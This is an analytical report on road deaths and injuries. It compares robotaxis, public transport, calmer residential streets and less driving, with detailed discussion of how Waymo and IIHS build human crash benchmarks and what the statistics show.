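# Self-driving cars, public transport and calmer residential streets: comparing their effect on road deaths and injuries

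## What is being compared, and how road risk is counted

Governments try to cut road deaths and injuries through laws for drivers, vehicle standards, street design and the supply of other ways to travel. A city rarely has the money or political support to do all of this at once. It can welcome self-driving cars, expand public transport, calm its residential streets or try to reduce total driving. These options address different parts of the problem, and their supporters tend to measure results in different units, so a fair comparison must first settle how to count results.

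### The four options

A self-driving car does all the driving within set areas and conditions, without human supervision. This is Level 4 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 0 the human drives, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the human must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car does not need a human to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car could drive itself on any road and in any conditions a human driver could manage. Many people call Level 2 systems "self-driving", but crash figures for those systems do not apply to Level 4 cars.

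Level 4 cars on public roads are usually robotaxis, which riders hire by the trip. Analysts compare their crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo, a large American operator, has so far compared well with this benchmark. Robotaxis also drive empty miles, with no passenger aboard, while they wait for a request or go to a pick-up. They may also create added driving, miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, if they make car travel easier, cheaper or more pleasant.

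Public transport means buses, trams, metros and trains. Its effect on safety depends on mode shift, which is when people change from one way of travelling to another. A new bus route takes cars off the road if its riders used to drive, but not if they used to walk.

Cities calm residential streets in two ways, which they often combine. Traffic calming slows drivers with humps, narrower lanes and lower speed limits. A low-traffic neighbourhood is a residential area closed to through traffic by planters, bollards or cameras, though every address stays reachable by car. A persistent concern about low-traffic neighbourhoods is that they might push traffic onto boundary roads, the main roads at their edges. Most of the evidence on street measures comes from Britain and the rest of Europe, while most of the evidence on self-driving cars comes from the United States, so a city using either set of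 results has to consider how closely its own streets resemble those in the studies.

A city can try to achieve less driving overall by charging drivers to enter the centre, raising parking charges, or building homes nearer to shops and work. This option overlaps with the others, since a good metro and closing residential shortcuts to through traffic both discourage some car trips. It differs in that it aims to reduce the total miles vehicles travel across the whole city, by whatever means.

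### National death tolls

In the United States, the official count of road deaths comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths for 2025, down 6.7% from 39,254 in 2024. The 2025 rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. NHTSA expects to revise the total slightly in early 2027. Its November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, although Americans drove 0.8% more.

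Road deaths per resident are much higher in the United States than in the European Union. The 2025 US estimate is roughly 108 deaths per million residents, based on the 2024 population of about 340 million. The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives a final EU count of 19,350 deaths. Sweden had the lowest rate in the EU, 19 per million, followed by Denmark with 24, and Bulgaria had the highest, 71, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026). The EU average was 43, and Norway, which is outside the EU, matched Sweden's 19, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Europe is moving at two speeds on road safety* (2026), based on a study by the European Transport Safety Council. At Sweden's rate, the United States would have had about 6,500 road deaths in 2025. Even Bulgaria's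 rate is about a third below the American one.

Comparing the United States with Great Britain helps to show where such a gap comes from. The transport research company TRL (2026) reports 1,538 deaths in Great Britain in 2025, or four per billion vehicle-miles. The American rate is eleven. Britain has about 68 million people, so it had about 23 deaths per million. The American toll is therefore nearly five times the British one per resident, but only about two and a half to three times per mile (a range because TRL's four is rounded). The remaining factor, roughly one and a half to two, is there because Americans drive more miles per person.

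Death counts also depend on definitions. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, counts 42,789 motor-vehicle deaths for 2024, 9% more than NHTSA. The totals differ because, according to the Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, it includes deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths away from public traffic, whereas NHTSA counts only traffic deaths within 30 days. This difference is larger than the fall in deaths from 2024 to 2025, so taking one year from one source and the next year from the other can hide a real fall or show a false one.

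### One identity, three factors

Estimates of what an option saves can all start from the same identity:

deaths = vehicle-miles × crashes per vehicle-mile × deaths per crash

A vehicle-mile is one vehicle travelling one mile, with or without anyone inside. Vehicle-miles are the usual measure of exposure, the amount of travel during which a crash could happen. The crash rate is the number of crashes per vehicle-mile, which analysts normally state per million vehicle-miles and for a given severity of crash. Multiplying vehicle-miles by the crash rate gives the number of crashes of that severity on a street, in a city or in a country.

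Road deaths equal miles driven times crashes per mile times deaths per crash. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that Americans drove 3,294 billion vehicle-miles in 2024, police reported 6.18 million crashes, and 39,254 people died. That is 1.88 crashes per million vehicle-miles and one death for every 157 crashes. Deaths fell 4.3% from 41,025 in 2023 even though driving rose 1.5%, because the crash rate fell 0.8% and deaths per crash fell 5.0%. On these figures, nearly all of the improvement came from crashes becoming less deadly. This split is a little uncertain because NHTSA estimates the number of crashes from a sample, and the change in that number was not statistically significant.

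The crash rate and the number of deaths per crash must use the same severity threshold. In 2024 there were 36,297 fatal crashes, or about one per 91 million vehicle-miles, with an average of 1.08 deaths each. Multiplying these two rates gives the same number of deaths per vehicle-mile as before. Multiplying the fatal-crash rate by deaths per police-reported crash gives a meaningless result, and this is an easy mistake to make when the two numbers come from different studies. Because fatal crashes are rare, studies of a small fleet or a single neighbourhood rely on injuries instead.

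The options enter the identity at different points.

| Option | Vehicle-miles | Crashes per vehicle-mile | Deaths per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | May rise, through empty miles and added driving | Main target | May fall, if the cars keep to lower speeds |
| Public transport | Main target, through mode shift | Depends on how buses and trams compare with the cars they replace | Depends on the vehicles and on who is walking to the stop |
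| Traffic calming | Little change, perhaps a small fall | Should fall | Should fall, because impacts are slower |
| Low-traffic neighbourhood | Fall inside the area; may rise on boundary roads | May change as traffic thins | May change with speed |
| Less driving overall | Main target | May go either way | May rise, if emptier roads are faster |

The table describes mechanisms, and some of the effects it lists as possible may turn out to be zero. But it shows that few options change only one factor, and that a change in one factor can offset a change in another. The clearest American example is the spring of 2020. Based on the deaths and death rates in NHTSA's quarterly series, Americans drove about 24% fewer miles in April to June of that year than in the same months of 2019. Yet deaths fell only from 9,193 to 9,164, because deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles rose from 1.09 to 1.43. A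 pandemic is a poor model for a city's transport plan, and the people who stopped driving were hardly a random sample of drivers. Still, the example shows that 10% less driving doesn't automatically mean 10% fewer deaths.

People have long disagreed about whether to focus on having fewer vehicles or better ones. One side holds that fewer vehicles reduce risk more reliably, because miles that nobody drives cannot hurt anyone inside or outside a car, and this benefit does not depend on a technology performing as promised. The other side replies that cities seldom get people to drive much less, and that human failings cause a great deal of risk that a better driver could remove. By NHTSA's count, 30% of American road deaths in 2024 were in crashes involving a driver or rider with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, and 29% were in crashes involving speeding.

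### Per mile, per passenger, per trip, per resident

Deaths or crashes per vehicle-mile are useful for comparing drivers on the same roads, which is why self-driving companies use them. But these rates do not account for how much people drive. Suppose the residents of a city of one million drive 5 billion miles a year, and 50 people die on its roads. That is 1.0 death per 100 million vehicle-miles and 50 deaths per million residents. Now suppose self-driving cars cut the death rate per mile by a quarter, to 0.75, but make travel so easy that driving grows by 60%, to 8 billion miles. Deaths rise to 60 a year, a 20% increase per resident, even though each mile is 25% safer. With that cut in the death rate, deaths per resident rise only if driving grows by more than a third, and 60% is a large increase. The example shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but it is not evidence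 that they will.

Deaths per mile and deaths per resident have both fallen in the United States, but by different amounts. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gives a fall of 64% in deaths per mile between 1975 and 2024, but only 44% in deaths per resident. Driving per head therefore rose by about 56%, which offset a good part of the gain from safer miles. The lowest American death rate on record was 1.08 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2014, when 32,744 people died. The rate in 2025 was almost as low, but about 3,900 more people died, mostly because Americans drove more.

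A passenger-mile is one person carried one mile, which makes it a fairer unit for comparing vehicles of different sizes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bus has three injury crashes per million vehicle-miles and a car has one. With 20 people on the bus and 1.5 in the car, the bus has 0.15 crashes per million passenger-miles and the car has 0.67. The bus's crash rate is three times the car's per vehicle-mile, but less than a quarter of the car's per passenger-mile. Empty miles raise the rate per passenger-mile. If a robotaxi crashes as often per vehicle-mile as the car and carries the same 1.5 people when occupied, but drives two of every five miles empty, it has 1.11 crashes per million passenger-miles.

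Injury rates per passenger-mile can mislead, though, depending on whose injuries they include. If a bus hits a cyclist and nobody aboard is hurt, a rate based only on passengers' injuries counts the journey as injury-free. It also leaves out the walk to the stop, which for some riders may be the most dangerous part of the trip.

Risk per trip is a suitable measure for policies that change how far people travel. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives death rates by type of road. In 2025 there were roughly 0.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles on urban interstates (motorways) and roughly 1.2 on urban arterials, the main roads that carry traffic across a town. At those rates, a ten-mile drive to a distant supermarket by interstate carries a risk of about 5 deaths per 100 million trips, and a three-mile drive to a nearer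 one by arterial carries a risk of about 3.6. The shorter drive is safer per trip, even though it is more than twice as dangerous per mile. Risk per trip doesn't account for how many trips people make, so if they go to the nearer shop twice as often, the safety advantage is lost.

Deaths per resident is the measure closest to what a health department cares about, and it doesn't improve just because people travel more miles. It can be misleading, though. A town where people are too frightened to walk may have very few pedestrian deaths, but that doesn't make its streets safe. In a small city that fills with commuters every morning, the rate includes commuters' deaths but leaves commuters out of the population. Deaths per resident, or total deaths if the population is steady, should still be the basis for choosing between options that change how much people travel, with the rates per mile and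 per trip used to estimate it.

Most neighbourhoods have too few road deaths to support firm conclusions, so studies, especially British ones, combine deaths with serious injuries and count people "killed or seriously injured". In the United States in 2024, about 62 people were injured for each one killed. The combined count and the number of deaths can move in opposite directions. In Great Britain in 2025, TRL reports, deaths fell by 4% while the number killed or seriously injured rose by 4%, to 29,918. Among cyclists, deaths fell for the fifth year running while the number killed or seriously injured rose by 14%, according to the cycling news site road.cc. Part of any such change may come from how casualties are reported. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) uses casualties reported by the police. Cyclists have no duty to tell the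 police about a collision, so the department considers their less serious injuries among the most likely to be missing from the data.

### Which roads people die on

NHTSA's estimates for 2025 divide American deaths among three classes of road, in town and country.

| Type of road | Deaths, 2025 | Share of all deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles (lowest and highest month) |
|---|---|---|---|
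| Urban interstates | 2,813 | 8% | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Urban arterials | 13,551 | 37% | 1.09 to 1.29 |
| Urban collectors and local streets | 4,430 | 12% | 0.68 to 0.91 |
| Rural interstates | 1,823 | 5% | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| Rural arterials | 7,260 | 20% | 1.52 to 2.08 |
| Rural collectors and local roads | 6,763 | 18% | 1.65 to 2.34 |

Main roads in towns account for by far the most deaths. NHTSA includes residential streets in its urban collector and local class, but does not separate them from collectors, the streets that carry local traffic to the arterials. The whole class accounts for 12% of all road deaths and 21% of urban ones (4,430 of 20,794), so the shares for residential streets can be no higher than these.

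This limits how many deaths a measure can prevent if it affects only residential streets. The limit is the share of deaths that occur on the treated streets multiplied by the proportion of those deaths the measure prevents. If American cities halved deaths on every urban collector and local street, they would save about 2,200 lives a year, which is 11% of urban deaths and 6% of the national total. No city treats every street, so the actual saving would be smaller. The saving can exceed this limit if closing a neighbourhood to through traffic leads some people to give up car trips, because main roads become safer too. If the traffic moves to a boundary road instead, part of the saving is lost.

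Residential measures could affect a larger share of serious injuries than of deaths, at least in Scotland. Transport Scotland's *Casualties by type of road* shows that built-up roads, those with speed limits of 40 mph or less, had 31% of the deaths in 2025 (42 of 134) and 55% of the serious injuries. These roads include busy urban main roads as well as quiet streets, so both shares are upper limits on what residential measures could prevent.

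Geography limits the other options as well. Rural roads accounted for 43% of American road deaths in 2025, but robotaxis, metro lines and congestion charges operate mostly in cities. Rural arterials have a death rate well above that of urban ones. Self-driving cars, which don't get drunk or fall asleep, might help there, but only if someone chooses to run them on those roads.

### Inside and outside the vehicle

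In 2024, 62% of the people who died on American roads were inside a car, truck, bus or similar vehicle. The other 38% were on foot, on a bicycle or on a motorcycle. In 1996 the split was 80 to 20, according to NHTSA data. In urban areas it is now almost even, with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside motor vehicles making up 31% of deaths and motorcyclists another 18%. In rural areas those shares are 9% and 13%.

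Part of the difference is in how deadly crashes are. About one in eleven pedestrians killed or injured in crashes in 2024 died, compared with about one in 85 occupants of cars and light trucks. Traffic past a crowded pavement and traffic on a motorway may therefore have similar crash rates per mile but very different death tolls. An option that mainly protects occupants can also improve the national figures while doing little for a dense city. NHTSA estimates that deaths fell generally in 2025 except among cyclists, whose deaths rose 4%, to 1,148. Pedestrian deaths fell 8%, to 6,529.

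Street calming cannot protect all of these people either. More than 1,100 pedestrians died on freeways and interstates in 2024, 15% of all pedestrian deaths, according to *US pedestrian deaths fall third straight year* from the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the state road-safety offices. Motorcyclists, 6,228 of whom died that year, are hard to protect under any of the options. Safer cars would save those who die because a driver failed to see them, but not a rider who runs off the road on a bend with no other vehicle involved.

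## Estimating how much safer a self-driving car is per mile

Estimating how much self-driving cars lower the crash rate requires a self-driving fleet's crash rate and a human benchmark to compare it with. The fleet's rate is easier to calculate, because American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA and Waymo also publishes its mileage. The benchmark takes far more work, and two careful teams can build it differently and get very different answers for the same city.

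### Building a human benchmark

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, so the reports include scraped undercarriages and contact with parking gate arms. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or at least about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes. Anyone who divided all of Waymo's reports by its miles and compared the result with police records would therefore wrongly conclude that the cars were dangerous.

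The first step is to pick kinds of crash that both sets of records capture. Waymo's Safety Impact page uses three main ones: crashes in which anyone reported an injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo looks at the worst injury to anyone involved, including people on foot and in other cars, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which its car was parked or nothing touched its car, because police records do not count such vehicles either.

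A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the rate for human drivers it is compared with has to count vehicles too. The national rate of about 1.9 crashes per million miles counts a collision between two cars once. Counted by vehicle, the rate in 2022 was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. With 1.9 as the benchmark, an average driver would look about 75% more dangerous than average.

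The third step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the number of police-reported injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the injury-crash benchmark by 47%. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of the published 82%.

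Waymo also removes motorway crashes and miles from the human records and keeps only passenger vehicles. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's cars have driven few motorway miles so far. Including motorways would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where robotaxis operate.

The last step reweights the benchmark to match where the fleet drives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. They drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, so the city average is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the right benchmark is 4.8. If the fleet has 1.2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 57% below the city average but 75% below the reweighted benchmark. Waymo does the same with small map cells, weighting each cell's human crash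 rate by the miles its own cars drive there.

Waymo still cannot adjust the comparison for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of its cities gets much snow. The benchmark also averages over all driving, including by drunk, tired and distracted people. That average is useful to a city estimating the effect of replacing ordinary driving with robotaxis, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

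### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance. Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer. An airbag went off in about 80 of Waymo's crashes, compared with 437 expected for human drivers, which is also 82% fewer. Three of Waymo's crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected, or 95% fewer. Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

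Chance has little effect on the larger counts, but it matters for a count of three crashes. At 95% confidence, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the true reduction in deaths and serious injuries combined could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, describes the method and covers 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The crashes come from mandatory federal reports, but the mileage is Waymo's own figure.

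Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, recounts a study of 25.3 million driverless miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injury, which is 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. Liability claims measure harm for which others held Waymo responsible, so they mostly leave out crashes in which somebody else ran into a Waymo. Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims is a small number.

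### The Insurance Institute's estimate, and why it differs

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every Level 4 operator. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or involved a human driver, along with two that had unusable descriptions. For the remaining 736, they used the company's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%, and counted every "maybe" as a yes, which if anything makes the self-driving cars look less safe.

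Only Waymo had published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles, again excluding motorways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the federal data allow a rough check. They include a mention of the police for 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of the rest.

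IIHS's 68% reduction covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% covers crashes with injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS reduction is 81%, almost identical to Waymo's. However, Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, while Teoh and colleagues count 0.28, because they excluded cases such as a person who complained of pain and then left the scene. The two sets of rates for human drivers differ by a similar factor overall, but not in every city.

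| Area | Human injury-crash rate per million miles, Waymo's benchmark | Human injury-crash rate per million miles, IIHS | Reduction, Waymo | Reduction, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 78% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 75% |
| All areas in each analysis | 3.77 | 1.49 | 82% | 81% |

Waymo's benchmark is 1.47 times the IIHS rate in Phoenix and 1.44 times in Los Angeles. The correction for unreported injuries multiplies the police count by 1.47, so it can account for the whole gap in both cities. In San Francisco the ratio is 5.3, and the correction leaves a factor of about 3.6 unexplained. Geography probably explains most of that, because Waymo's cars were driving roughly within the city itself, while the IIHS data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's benchmark also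 gives most weight to the dense streets its cars use.

This is why Waymo reports its largest reduction in San Francisco, while IIHS finds one of its smallest there. IIHS puts the reduction in all police-reportable crashes in the city at 35%, based on 25 crashes against about 38 expected. Allowing for chance, the range is about 4% to 58%. Comparing city-centre miles with a mostly suburban benchmark tends to understate the gain, so the true figure for San Francisco is probably higher than 35%. How much higher depends on how well Waymo's reweighting reflects the streets its cars use.

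The two sources disagree most about cyclists. Waymo reports 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found no clear reduction, with three crashes against about 2.5 expected at the human rate. Its confidence interval runs from a 62% reduction to more than three times the human rate, so the result is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase. The benchmarks differ too. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates about 0.05 crashes with cyclists, probably because cyclists are more common in the dense areas that Waymo's method weights most heavily. The IIHS sample is just as small for pedestrians, with one crash against about four expected. The evidence on cyclist and pedestrian safety therefore comes almost entirely from Waymo's own comparison, which has much larger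 counts but a benchmark that depends more on modelling.

### The crashes that disappear and the crashes that remain

Waymo's figures for injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles show that self-driving cars reduce some kinds of crash more than others.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
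| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersection crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Many of these happen because a driver runs a light, misjudges a gap or fails to look, and a car that monitors all directions and obeys the signals rarely makes these mistakes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have, and in most of them the Waymo is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos only 40% less often than into the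 back of human-driven cars, and that reduction could be due to chance.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern using a method that does not need mileage data and so can include every operator. Jang used a language model to sort companies' descriptions of self-driving crashes into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes, then compared the mix of crash types in the two groups. This comparison can show how the crashes differ, but not whether self-driving cars crash less often. The share of crashes that involved a left turn across oncoming traffic was between a quarter and a half as large for self-driving cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was between a fifth and a little over half as large. Jang found that sorting errors could not explain the single-vehicle result. The left-turn result is less secure, because the federal files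 provide no direct way to check how the model coded those crashes.

In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, self-driving cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the car ahead. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because each rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind. The difference could mean that self-driving cars rarely hit the car ahead, or that they brake so abruptly that people often hit them. The IIHS rates support the first explanation, because other drivers do not appear to hit Waymos from behind any more often per mile than they hit one another.

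Individual crash reports give a better idea of what the remaining crashes are like. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, something hit a moving Waymo. An earlier review by the same newsletter, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* (2025), found that one of 38 crashes was clearly Waymo's fault and three more might have been.

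Most of Waymo's own mistakes were bad stops. In October 2025 a routing error sent one of its cars onto a motorway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in a live lane just past an entrance ramp. A driver who tried to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this because nothing touched the Waymo, although the stopped car plainly helped to cause the crash. Police records also leave out human drivers who cause crashes without contact, so the omission is methodologically fair. But the published rates still miss a kind of harm that a cautious self-driving car may be more prone to cause than a human driver.

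Before such evidence existed, many safety researchers expected a much smaller benefit. In 2020 Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes to estimate how many would be prevented if every vehicle drove itself. They assumed that self-driving cars would perceive everything perfectly and never become incapacitated, but would otherwise make the same choices as people. On those assumptions, only about a third of crashes would be prevented, with 24% attributed to failures to perceive a hazard and 10% to drunk, drowsy or otherwise incapacitated drivers. Most of the rest involved choices, such as driving too fast or making an illegal manoeuvre. They warned that these crashes would continue unless designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

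Waymo largely did that, with cars designed to keep to the speed limit, and its reductions are at least twice as large as the 2020 estimate. That estimate concerns a world with no human drivers, while Waymo's cars share the road with people who run into them. This makes the gap more striking, because a fleet surrounded by human drivers has less chance to avoid crashes. The 2020 assumption about choices is still a useful warning, however, since a company could decide to make its cars drive faster or more boldly.

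### Objections to the estimates

About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Fewer people can be hurt when a car is empty, which could partly explain a lower injury rate. Of 31 crashes with an empty Waymo, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of 33 with someone aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often self-driving and human crashes cause an injury. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars. It adds that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes, even though its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

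If the 31 crashes with an empty car had harmed people as often as the 33 with occupants, Waymo would have had about 29 harmful crashes instead of 21, counting crashes of unknown severity as harmful on both sides. Its advantage over human drivers in the injury rate would shrink from 75% to about 66%, while the 68% reduction in all police-reportable crashes would not change. Some of the benefit of driving empty can fairly be counted as real, because an empty car has no driver to injure. Whether the empty miles add traffic, and so crashes, is a separate question.

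Software changes are harder to account for, because Waymo updates its cars regularly and a record built up by old versions may not reflect the safety of the current one. Jang's paper on insurance pricing treats each release as a new risk. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the cars have become more assertive in San Francisco after years of driving too politely. So far the data show no decline in safety. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate in the IIHS data fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. In the main crash types that Waymo listed through December 2025, its cars had 111 injury crashes against 645 expected, or 83% fewer. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals leaves 56 against 344 for the first half of 2026, or 84% fewer.

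How quickly a bad software release would show up in crash counts depends on the severity of the crashes it causes. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in early 2026 and had roughly 11 injury crashes a month, so a doubling would probably be visible within a month or two. It has a crash with a death or serious injury about once every 90 million miles, or every five months. If a release doubled only the rate of these crashes, proving the increase from crash counts could take years.

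It is also uncertain whether the safety gain carries over to new cities. Waymo (2026) cites Atlanta, where its first 5.4 million miles brought 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, as evidence that it does. Jang's more cautious pricing model gives a city's own record between 12% and 46% of the weight when estimating its risk, and takes the rest from what other cities have in common. A city that is about to admit robotaxis has no record of its own, so its estimate has to rely on data from places whose streets, weather and drivers may differ.

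Critics also point out that people help the cars remotely. Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker in confusing situations. This does not bias the crash rate, because the rate describes the whole system, including the helpers. But if a company cut the number of helpers per car, or if the connection failed, the past rate would no longer describe the service. Federal data do not help here. Teoh and colleagues note that the files do not distinguish workers who give advice from those who control the vehicle, and that Waymo and Cruise, a former rival, coded their driverless cars differently.

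The most important limit is that the evidence covers one company. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Understanding AI found that Tesla removes almost everything of substance from its public crash reports. Apollo Go, a Chinese service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data. The one early comparison of two companies, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that in San Francisco Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the human benchmark and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Until there is more data, a city offered another company's robotaxis should not assume that they are as safe as Waymo's.

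### How much is known about deaths

In January 2026, the transport writer Zipper (2026) argued that we still don't know if robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Since then, the evidence that they are safer has become strong for injuries, at least for Waymo. We still don't know for deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare.

The American death rate in 2024 was 1.19 per 100 million vehicle-miles. If a fleet had exactly that death rate, r, the chance that it would drive m miles without a death is e^(−rm). A record with no deaths is good evidence of a lower rate only when that chance falls below 5%, which happens when rm reaches the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 1.19 per 100 million gives about 250 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument well known. It used the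 lower rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would have taken a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12 years. It also calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate to within 20%.

Waymo now drives 100 million miles in six months, so the threshold is within reach. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and each death raises the number of miles needed.

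Like a count of crashes, the national death rate is the wrong benchmark because it doesn't count the vehicles involved. A collision between two cars that kills one person adds one death to the national toll but puts two vehicles in a fatal crash. A fair benchmark counts each vehicle in a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Because this benchmark is higher than the death rate, it is easier to show that self-driving cars have a lower rate.

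| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.19 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 399 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 529 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 652 million | 352 million |

Driverless Waymos have been in at least three fatal crashes. In January 2025, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot, and another car then hit the rider. According to the federal report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was moving at 8 mph and yielding to a pedestrian. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then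 hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Three is a minimum because it comes from press coverage, not an official total.

The first two of these crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had about six fatal-crash involvements over that distance, so the best estimate is that Waymo's rate is about two-thirds lower. With so few events, the 95% range is from 96% lower to 21% higher. If Waymo were as likely as a human driver to be in a fatal crash, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer such crashes over that distance. The estimate may also be too favourable to Waymo, because nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and people die less often on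 slow streets.

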